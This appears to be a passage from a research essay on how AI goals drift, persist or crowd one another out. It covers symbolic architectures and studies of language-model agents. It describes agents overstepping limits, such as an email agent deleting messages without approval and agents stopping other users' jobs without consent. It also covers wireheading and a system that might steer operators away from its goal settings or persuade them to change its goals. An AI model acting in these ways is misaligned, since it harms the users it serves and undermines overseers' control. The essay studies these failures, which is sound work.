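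Yudkowsky proposed that the system invent plans with local rules that need little computation, then verify the whole path from the subgoal to the supergoal, his word for a goal at the top of the chain, before carrying out a plan. This would catch some cases in which a change to the supergoal had not yet reached the subgoals below it.

He also suggested recording where each mental shortcut came from, so that the system can cancel the shortcut when the subgoal behind it lapses. To illustrate the danger, he imagined a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "six-thirteen" because it has formed the habit of starting with six.

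Checking the path need not take long. If the robot has 200 subgoals, each five links from the top, and checking a link takes 0.01 cycles, a full check takes 10 cycles. Running a full check once every 1,000 cycles would use 1 per cent of the robot's time. Checking only the path behind the next action would take 0.05 cycles.

But the system can't tell whether its stored belief about batteries is wrong by consulting only that belief. It has to compare the belief with recent evidence, which takes much longer. Small errors also add up along the chain. If each of five links holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only 59 per cent of the time.

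### How a subgoal can override its supergoal

"Subgoal stomp" is Yudkowsky's term for pursuing a subgoal in a way that damages the goal it was meant to serve. *Subgoal stomp*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the more standard term as "goal displacement", meaning that something valued as a means becomes an end. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the answer.

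He sees two main ways this could happen. The AI may not look far enough ahead to notice what its plan will do. He suggests using a rough measure of an action's size, such as the mass of material it affects, to decide how carefully to examine the consequences. Or the designer may give the AI a top-level goal that is only a means to what the designer wants. A warehouse manager who wants reliable deliveries might give a robot the top-level goal of keeping its battery above 80 per cent. The robot could then spend the day at the charger while parcels pile up.

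Yudkowsky expected mistakes caused by lack of foresight to become rarer as systems became more intelligent, and he expected harmless ones to show up in the laboratory before serious ones. This is reasonable for sudden, conspicuous errors, but less reassuring for a subgoal whose balance rises by a fraction of a unit each cycle, because no single cycle looks like a failure. He did consider that a million small decisions could add up to a large mistake that no check on a single decision would catch, but he thought this was unlikely to cause harm.

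His argument also assumes a goal system without currency. In his formal model, the value of an outcome is:

the sum, over all supergoals, of (how far the outcome fulfils the supergoal × how desirable that supergoal is)

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. A subgoal has no value of its own in this calculation, so it cannot accumulate value. Yudkowsky therefore dismisses the idea that an AI's thoughts about curiosity could grow stronger until they displaced its other goals. He thinks the "strength" of a thought is a human notion that may make no sense for an AI.

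In CogPrime, though, goals do have a strength. It is recorded as a balance, which can remain after the reason for it has gone. His argument would apply to an attention economy only if the system regularly recalculated every subgoal's balance from the top-level goals.

### Is it always bad for a subgoal to become independent?

Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, expects subgoals to become independent of their parent goals and often welcomes this. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he calls the process goal alienation. When NARS derives a new goal, it first uses the goal to adjust an event's "desire-value", which measures how desirable the event is given all the goals NARS has considered so far. NARS actively pursues only events with high desire-values. It then processes a goal that passes this test independently, even if the parent goal is no longer active, and the new goal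 may end up hindering its parent.

Wang argues that a system with limited resources cannot always remember how it derived every goal and consult that history. A subgoal may also remain useful after its parent goal is gone, because other goals need it or because the parent will return. He says that people who enjoy music, or who do science for its own sake, benefit from subgoals outlasting their parents in this way. In his view, an AI that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would have no intelligence at all.

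In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues make a safety argument using the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. The person had come to value helping for its own sake, so they still valued it after the original reason was gone. Similarly, a robot that learned to slow down near people because a supervisor penalised it for speeding should keep slowing down after the supervisor leaves.

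These are good reasons not to delete every subgoal whose original reason has lapsed, but weaker reasons for losing track of where subgoals came from. The name of a parent goal takes up little memory, and a system that keeps it can review the subgoal later and still decide to retain it. Without a review, the process that preserves careful driving will also preserve battery hoarding.

Wang accepts that independent goals make an AI harder to control, but does not conclude that the AI will eventually get out of control. Every derived goal comes from a parent goal and a belief, and the system forms its beliefs from experience. A designer therefore has to consider the system's experience as carefully as its original goals.

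### What happens when a funder withdraws?

CogPrime lets a goal withdraw a promise at any time, so a designer might expect funding to keep subgoals under control. We can test this on the battery subgoal by treating its 50 units as promises of 15, 15 and 20.

Suppose the delivery goal withdraws after the subgoal has redeemed 10 of the 15 units it was promised. The withdrawal cancels only the remaining 5. The subgoal keeps the 10 it redeemed, if it has not spent them, and the other two goals still promise it 35. Its funding falls from 50 to 45, and it remains the best-funded goal in the system.

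If the subgoal had redeemed 10 units from each of the three goals and all of them then withdrew, it would still hold 30 units. It would lose its standing as a goal, because CogPrime measures this by the promises an item holds, but no rule requires it to refund the money. If it were charged 10 per cent of its balance each cycle and had no income, it would fall below a focus cut-off of 4 units after 20 cycles. Wages could keep it in focus much longer, since an income of 0.4 units a cycle would stop its balance from falling below 4.

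Withdrawal is least useful when the reason for a subgoal no longer holds but the system still believes that the subgoal helps, because a goal then has no grounds for withdrawing its promise. The designer could make promises expire after, say, 100 cycles, so that each renewal requires recent evidence. Paying in instalments of 2 units would also limit how much money a subgoal could hold when its funders withdrew their promises.

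Both rules would interrupt some useful work. For example, if a review is late, a procedure might run out of money while the robot is halfway across the warehouse. Neither rule stops a movement that the robot has already started, so the robot also needs a stop button that works no matter how much money its goals have.

### Who controls the currency?

Whoever controls the money can change what the system pursues without touching the goal list. Suppose the designer has locked the brake-testing goal so that the system cannot edit or delete it. The goal has a balance of 10 units. Each of these changes would still weaken it:

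| Change | Effect on the brake-testing goal |
|---|---|
| The bank pays it 1 unit a cycle instead of 10 | Its income falls by 90 per cent |
| Its rent rises from 0.1 units a cycle to 1 | Without income, it lasts 10 cycles instead of 100 |
| The focus cut-off rises from 4 units to 12 | It drops out of the focus immediately |
| The switching threshold rises from 9 units to 40 | It needs a lead of 40 units to interrupt another goal |

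CogPrime's design lets the system adjust some of these settings. Goertzel and colleagues suggest that it could tune the focus cut-off by testing how well different values work. The selection threshold can also be an item in the same network as the system's other knowledge. Being able to adjust these settings is useful as the memory grows.

The designer could lose control because learning improves whatever the system measures. Suppose a learning program adjusts the bank's payments to raise the goals' average satisfaction. An extra unit raises the delivery goal's satisfaction by 0.8 points and the brake goal's by 0.1. If the program moves one unit a day from brakes to delivery, average satisfaction rises every day, and after ten days the brake goal's payment has fallen from 10 units to zero.

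A more capable system might tamper with the measurement itself, which researchers call wireheading. Herd and colleagues distinguish two forms. In motivation hacking, an agent edits the part of itself that decides what is worth doing. In representation hacking, it changes its picture of the world so that its goals appear fulfilled, as a robot would if it marked parcels as delivered without moving them.

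An agent might resist motivation hacking by predicting the state of the world after each action and judging it by its present goals. A robot whose goal is for parcels to reach customers would then reject an edit that made an empty van enough to satisfy it. Herd and colleagues find the logic sound in the abstract but doubt that an agent would have enough computing power to make such a full prediction for every thought. They suggest guiding thinking with learned estimates that need little computation and using full predictions to choose actions. This combination would still not prevent representation hacking. In a 2013 survey, Roman Yampolskiy also considered wireheading unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

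The warehouse robot's designer can at least prevent the learning program from changing the most important controls, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected code. These controls include the power to create currency and the bank's payments to top-level goals. The learning program could still adjust rents and thresholds within limits.

The limits need a fixed reference point. If the program may cut a payment of 10 units by a total of up to 20 per cent of its original value, the payment cannot fall below 8 units. If it may instead cut the current value by 20 per cent each day, the payment can fall to about 1 unit after ten days.

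### When may the system edit its own goals?

So far, the goal list has stayed the same while its influence on the system has changed. CogPrime's designers, Goertzel and colleagues, bar immature systems from editing the list, but they considered letting an advanced one do so. They take this possibility seriously because people change their goals too, but warn that the process is poorly understood and could lead to dramatically unpredictable behaviour.

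The restriction on immature systems would not stop the battery subgoal, because it became dominant without any edit to the list. Someone also has to decide when a system is mature. Yudkowsky similarly points out that an AI is probably mistaken if it concludes that it has outgrown safety rules meant for a young AI. It seems wiser to let people decide rather than the system.

As a rule of thumb, Goertzel and colleagues suggest that an advanced system consider making an item an official top-level goal if it consistently attracts large promises and serves a long-term purpose. The battery subgoal could meet both conditions even if the robot no longer needed batteries. Promotion would then give it direct funding from the bank and allow it maximum long-term importance, making the mistake much harder to undo. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not sufficient by itself.

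In 2014, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that a science of how top-level goals change basically did not exist. They wanted mathematical models before anyone experimented with a capable system. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself, could in principle change its own top-level goal. But they had no mathematical way to estimate how much time and memory this would take in a realistic setting, for a given level of confidence in its safety.

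Earlier work had the same gap. Goertzel (2008) warned in the introduction to a paper on preserving goals during self-modification that its equations did not prove anything. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, left open how far anyone could find general principles of goal dynamics.

### GOLEM and the fixed evaluator

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, proposed a structure that could be placed around many different AI systems. He gave an informal argument that it might preserve a system's initial goals while the system became radically more intelligent. An essay with the same aim, Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), describes how such a structure could work. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its goals. The main steps are:

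1. A search program looks for new programs that could run the system.
2. A prediction program estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to various possible futures.
3. A goal evaluator, which is separate from the system, rates how well each future fulfils the goals.
4. A fixed controlling program adopts the candidate with the highest expected rating.

The system can also improve its search and prediction programs. A hard-wired tester checks each new prediction program by measuring how well it would have predicted the past.

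For example, the robot's current program might have a 70 per cent chance of a future rated 80 and a 30 per cent chance of one rated 20, for an expected rating of 62. A candidate program with a 90 per cent chance of a future rated 90 and a 10 per cent chance of one rated zero has an expected rating of 81, so it replaces the current program. Another candidate would install a new evaluator that rates every future at 100. The existing evaluator must rate that plan first, and might rate the result at 5 because few parcels would arrive, so the controlling program would reject it.

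This arrangement would deal with the battery subgoal indirectly, without needing to identify which subgoal was at fault. It evaluates whole programs by their results, so it would replace an attention economy that hoarded batteries if the prediction program forecast better deliveries under another one.

Goertzel conjectured that such a system would keep its structure if preserving that structure was one of its goals, the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He had begun a proof but did not present one. The prediction program is another weak point, because checking it against the past is weak evidence of how well it can predict the effects of a change the system has never made.

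Goertzel thought the hardest problem was the evaluator, which has to update the details of the goals as the world changes while preserving their spirit. This takes judgement, and a second evaluator added to supervise the first would face the same problem.

### Should the top-level goals be locked?

A system that can edit its goals may spoil good ones, possibly faster than people can react. Locking the goals prevents this and gives an operator a definite list to compare with the system's behaviour. But it also protects the designer's mistakes. If the manager has told the robot to keep its battery above 80 per cent, the robot will stay at the charger because it can't change that goal.

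A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the designer has a 90 per cent chance of specifying a goal correctly, and a system that can edit the goal would repair half of all wrong ones. If *e* is the chance that it spoils a correct goal, the chance of ending up with a correct one is:

0.9 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × 0.5

This is better than a lock's 90 per cent only if *e* is below about 5.6 per cent. If the designer had only an even chance of being right, editing would be better for any *e* below 50 per cent. Locks therefore make most sense for simple goals that people can specify well, such as testing the brakes every 1,000 cycles.

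Locking a goal also preserves only its wording. Herd and colleagues note that an agent's concepts change as it learns, as when a person decides that "pets" should include cows. They conclude that hard-wiring a goal prevents one kind of change but makes this kind more dangerous, because the goal can no longer spread its value to related ideas. Goertzel and Pitt similarly suggest embedding top-level goals in a network of related concepts, which might continue to influence the system in much the same way if it lost a goal. This would make both good and bad goals more durable.

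The designer could prevent the system from changing its own goals but let an operator change them. This is the obvious choice for a warehouse robot, but it is less secure for a system that can plan around its operators. If the system judges every future by its present goals, it may predict that changing them will lead to fewer deliveries and adopt the subgoal of keeping operators away from the settings. That subgoal would serve every top-level goal that might be changed, so it could draw resources from all of them.

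By 2024, Goertzel had come to doubt that locking parts of a system against change could work at all for systems at or above human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that the adaptable parts of such a system would often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe people to change what it could not change itself. He adds that having several AIs watch one another would not help unless they had suitable motives. These are his judgements about future systems, not experimental results, and they are less worrying for a robot that can only carry parcels.

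Instead of locks, he proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. One kind aims for goals that eventually settle, and another lets them keep changing at a moderate pace. The mathematics for the first kind uses the contraction mapping theorem, which Ikle’ and colleagues applied to importance values. If the first revision shifts a goal's weight by 4 units and each later revision shifts it at most half as far as the one before, the total shift cannot exceed 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 8 units. A limit on pace alone is much weaker, because at 1 unit per revision, 100 revisions could move the weight by 100 units.

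Goertzel only sketches the proofs and says that no general, realistic approach will fully solve the problem. The theorem also implies that two robots revising their goals by the same contracting rule would end up with the same goals, even if their designers had given them different ones.

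## Do language-model agents show the same failures?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, for example to read files or send email. Most such agents have no currency ledger, and their goals are usually just sentences in the text they read. These goals still compete for room in the context window, which is the text the model can see at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They also compete for steps, because a step the agent uses for one goal isn't available for another.

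A language-model agent's context window corresponds loosely to CogPrime's attentional focus. A goal that drops out of the window can no longer guide the agent, but a goal that stays in it may also have little effect. Because the agent has no stored balance showing how much attention each goal has, researchers have to infer the failure from what the agent does, and the same behaviour can have several causes.

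### Memories rated from 1 to 10

*Generative Agents* (2023) came close to using importance values. It describes a simulated town whose characters ran on an early version of ChatGPT. Each character's list of memories was too long for the context window, so the program chose which ones to show the model by adding three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance measured how closely a memory matched the current situation. Recency fell by 0.5 per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halved in just under six days. The model rated importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when it stored the memory, giving 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. The program rescaled each of the three numbers to run from 0 to 1, then added them.

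The importance ratings also determined when a character stopped to reflect. Once the ratings of recent events totaled more than 150, the model came up with three questions based on the last 100 memories, looked up relevant memories, and stored its conclusions as new memories. This happened two or three times a day.

If the model began to rate everything two points higher, the program would still retrieve the same memories, because rescaling would cancel the rise. But the character would reflect more often, because the threshold for reflection is fixed at 150. It reflects after about 50 events when the average rating is 3, and after about 30 when the average is 5. A designer could check for this drift by having the model rate the same 50 memories once a month.

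The scale could also starve maintenance goals. The model rates how poignant each memory is, and the prompt's examples of a 1 are brushing teeth and making the bed, which are both maintenance. That makes sense for believable characters in a town. A warehouse robot with the same prompt would probably give a brake test a 1 or a 2 and an angry customer an 8. Both problems follow from the formula and the prompt, but nobody observed them in the town.

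*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, still counts this system among three foundational ones. Other agents remove material by age instead of importance. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested one such method on coding and research tasks. The agent keeps about the last 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a placeholder.

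### Instructions lost in a summary

The most common way to free up room in the context window is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes the work so far, and the summary replaces the original text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents do this, and that the coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

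In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. Yue explained that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

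Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

The cause is also uncertain, because compaction is Yue's own diagnosis. When someone blamed leftover instructions to "be proactive", she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new ones. Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to stop it herself. The agent may have read new messages only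 after finishing a long run of commands, in which case it lacked the kind of interrupt that Simon thought a mind with many needs must have.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case with a different model and the compaction prompt that OpenClaw had used. (This is Zhiqi Wang, not the Pei Wang who designed NARS.) They ran 100 sessions in which a user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval.

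The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent). This is good evidence that compaction can cause such an incident. But when the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which could explain why repeating the instruction did not always prevent deletions.

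*Governance Decay* (2026) contrasts two explanations for rules that stop working in long sessions. A summary may delete the rule, much as NARS deletes the lowest-priority task from a full bag. Or the rule may remain but lose influence as other text accumulates, much as importance inflation dilutes a fixed balance. Deletion is the more likely explanation in the inbox experiment, because the agent obeyed the rule until the text was summarized, even though the text had grown to 100,000 tokens.

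Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints in chat, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. Shorter contexts were much safer. In the tool-use tests, the summaries kept about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens. The researchers built each long chat by joining about 128 unrelated conversations, so a rule from the first one might reasonably have looked out of date. Their test on real coding sessions avoided this problem because the rules came from the original problem reports, and the best method there kept 28.6 per cent.

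Stronger models lose rules too. Salle and colleagues asked recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to rebuild a program from its behaviour while following three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet compacting earlier and more often hardly affected the quality of the work for the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to compare. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. In real users' coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

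This is close to what decay does to the robot's brake test, because new work keeps renewing the main task while nothing renews the rule. Here, though, the cause is a summary that gives priority to continuing the task, rather than the passage of time. It is also not quite starvation, since a starved goal is still on the list.

The obvious remedy is to store instructions outside the summary. The agents in *RECAP* (2026) keep the original task prompt word for word and add the summary and the latest action after it. This protects rules the user gave at the start but not those added later. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects constraints from the whole conversation, stores them separately and attaches them to each summary. It kept over 90 per cent of the constraints in all three settings.

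The extractor in effect reserves part of the context window for constraints, because the agent's other work can't push them out. Twenty constraints of 30 tokens each would take up only 0.6 per cent of a window of 100,000 tokens. But a constraint has to be removed from the list when the user withdraws it, or the agent will go on obeying it, like the robot that still avoids aisle 7 a year after the repair. Keeping a rule in view also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it, as the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show.

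### A temporary goal that stays

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that moved away from their goal even though they had it in view throughout. Four models managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of either raising profits or lowering emissions. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so money invested for one goal was unavailable for the other.

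To score drift, the researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent in the other, its drift was 0.2. They then added emails and news articles that argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to change. Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent's goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one reduced drift substantially.

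A harder test resembled the problem of a subgoal that persists after it is no longer needed. The agent's goal was to lower emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. When the fund reached a set size, the agent had to notice, switch back to lowering emissions and sell the polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested new money correctly in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

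In an attention economy, an obsolete subgoal persists because it still has currency. In these agents, the likely cause is the text the subgoal leaves in the context window, since 32 steps of chasing profit leave 32 examples of it. Arike and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. They conclude that the models were mainly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but they call the second test only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

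Newer models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025, which showed no drift over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal before the handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what they already held.

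Some of this drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini also kept old stocks when the prompt didn't state that the goal covered them, but not when the prompt did. Each condition had only 10 runs, and an inherited history had a quite different effect in a second simulation, about an emergency room. Still, copying is a plausible cause in both studies. A summary that removes the history also removes the bad examples, so compaction might sometimes stop drift, even though it can also lose safety rules.

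### One need crowds out another

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, observed what looks like monopolization. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple 100-step balancing tasks, with ten trials per model. In one task, the model divided up to 10 units a step between two stores. Each store had diminishing returns, and a separate penalty applied when their levels diverged.

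One run with Claude 3.5 Haiku started with sensible divisions, such as 3 and 7. From step 11, the model gave everything to the first store, and by step 100 the totals were 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, putting 10 units in the first store on the last step earned a reward of 0.9, while putting them in the second would have earned 6.3. The formulas also show that the penalty for imbalance had reached 460 a step.

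Diminishing returns even out the holdings in the robot's economy, but here one goal took over despite them, so the rewards cannot be the cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent answers, fall back on maximizing something when unsure, or treat the two goals as interchangeable. The first suggestion fits what Arike and colleagues found.

In another task, the model had to keep two levels near a target of 100. GPT-4o mini did this well at first, but in one run it then raised one level by larger and larger amounts, until that level was almost 11,000 above the target. Both models had little trouble when they had only one level to control, so they could evidently follow a target, and the difficulty came from having two levels.

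In one run of a third task, harvesting a resource that grows back, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units from step 34 onward, for no apparent reason. This too looks more like copying than thrashing, because the model was not switching between goals or losing time to switches.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns by hand and published selected runs without overall failure rates. The models also had to answer with only numbers, so they couldn't work through the problem in writing. Both models were old by 2026, and an agent that can reason before each step might do much better.

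### Teams in which nobody checks

Starvation is easier to recognise in a team of agents, because researchers can see which jobs nobody does. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five Anthropic models. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to compromise.

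Each team had a manager and eight coders, and the manager gave each coder one part of the program. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from the same model's behavior alone or from a team's results on another task.

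The agents knew about the safety goal but neglected it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. The researchers also estimated statistically how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team came from these three behaviours.

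| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team, in points | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The coders may have been following instructions, since each had one part to write, and a coder who rewrites everyone else's parts can cause trouble too. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

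The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. This is similar to reserving a share of attention, because part of the team's time goes to safety however much other work there is. Telling all eight coders that each of them was responsible for safety was less successful and did not reliably help, perhaps because it set aside nobody's time.

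But a scheduler enforces a reserved share, while only the prompt kept the lead working on safety. The lead also had authority, which a reserved share does not provide. Five per cent of the robot's cycles would let the brake goal test the brakes, but would not let it rewrite the delivery goal's route. Because the experiment gave the lead both time and authority, we can't tell from it which mattered more.

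The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, didn't lead to more testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made the coders more cautious in their own parts. That is more like giving the safety goal a higher weight. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. It brought every model back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and every model except Opus 4.6 on the news task. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

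### Several users and one budget

The agents in those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to a contest between goals. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a shared token budget that was always too small. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. *Worse Together* compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams whose agents could message each other.

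| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The figures are percentages of the best possible result. In a fourth setting, which covered shared food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

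As the number of teams sharing a token budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. When an agent never acted, its user's job starved, even though no rival had outbid the agent. Low scores were also associated with using tokens on work that never finished. Thrashing usually has this result, but it can also happen without any switching if agents start more jobs than the budget can complete. Denning's remedy for overloaded computers, running fewer programs at once, would suit either cause.

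Some agents behaved more like monopolists. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who watched only the total score would have seen an improvement.

At the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time in those scenarios, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80 per cent of cases, so missing information was not the usual problem. Instructions that included not passing urgent patients on to alternatives raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with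 84 per cent for the coordinator.

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. When the lead's instructions included ranking jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users beat the coordinator. This lead sets priorities for everyone, so it is more like a central planner and less like a reserved share than the safety lead was. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority.

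A lead can supply missing priorities, but adding one made little difference to the food orders and bookings, where the agents lacked information. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and let only a lead place the order, the agents honoured the request 47 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for a plain rerun. Agents often placed the order before a message with the request had reached their context. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 per cent.

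A single coordinator usually beat a team, but the teams had no prices, so this is little evidence against using a market to divide attention. Users indicated how much their jobs mattered only by describing deadlines and consequences, and an agent gave up nothing of its own when it took more of the budget. None of the experiments gave a single agent's goals separate budgets or had them bid against one another for steps or room in the context window. The experiments show that agents can neglect some goals and overpursue others without a currency, but they do not test whether a currency would make this better or worse.
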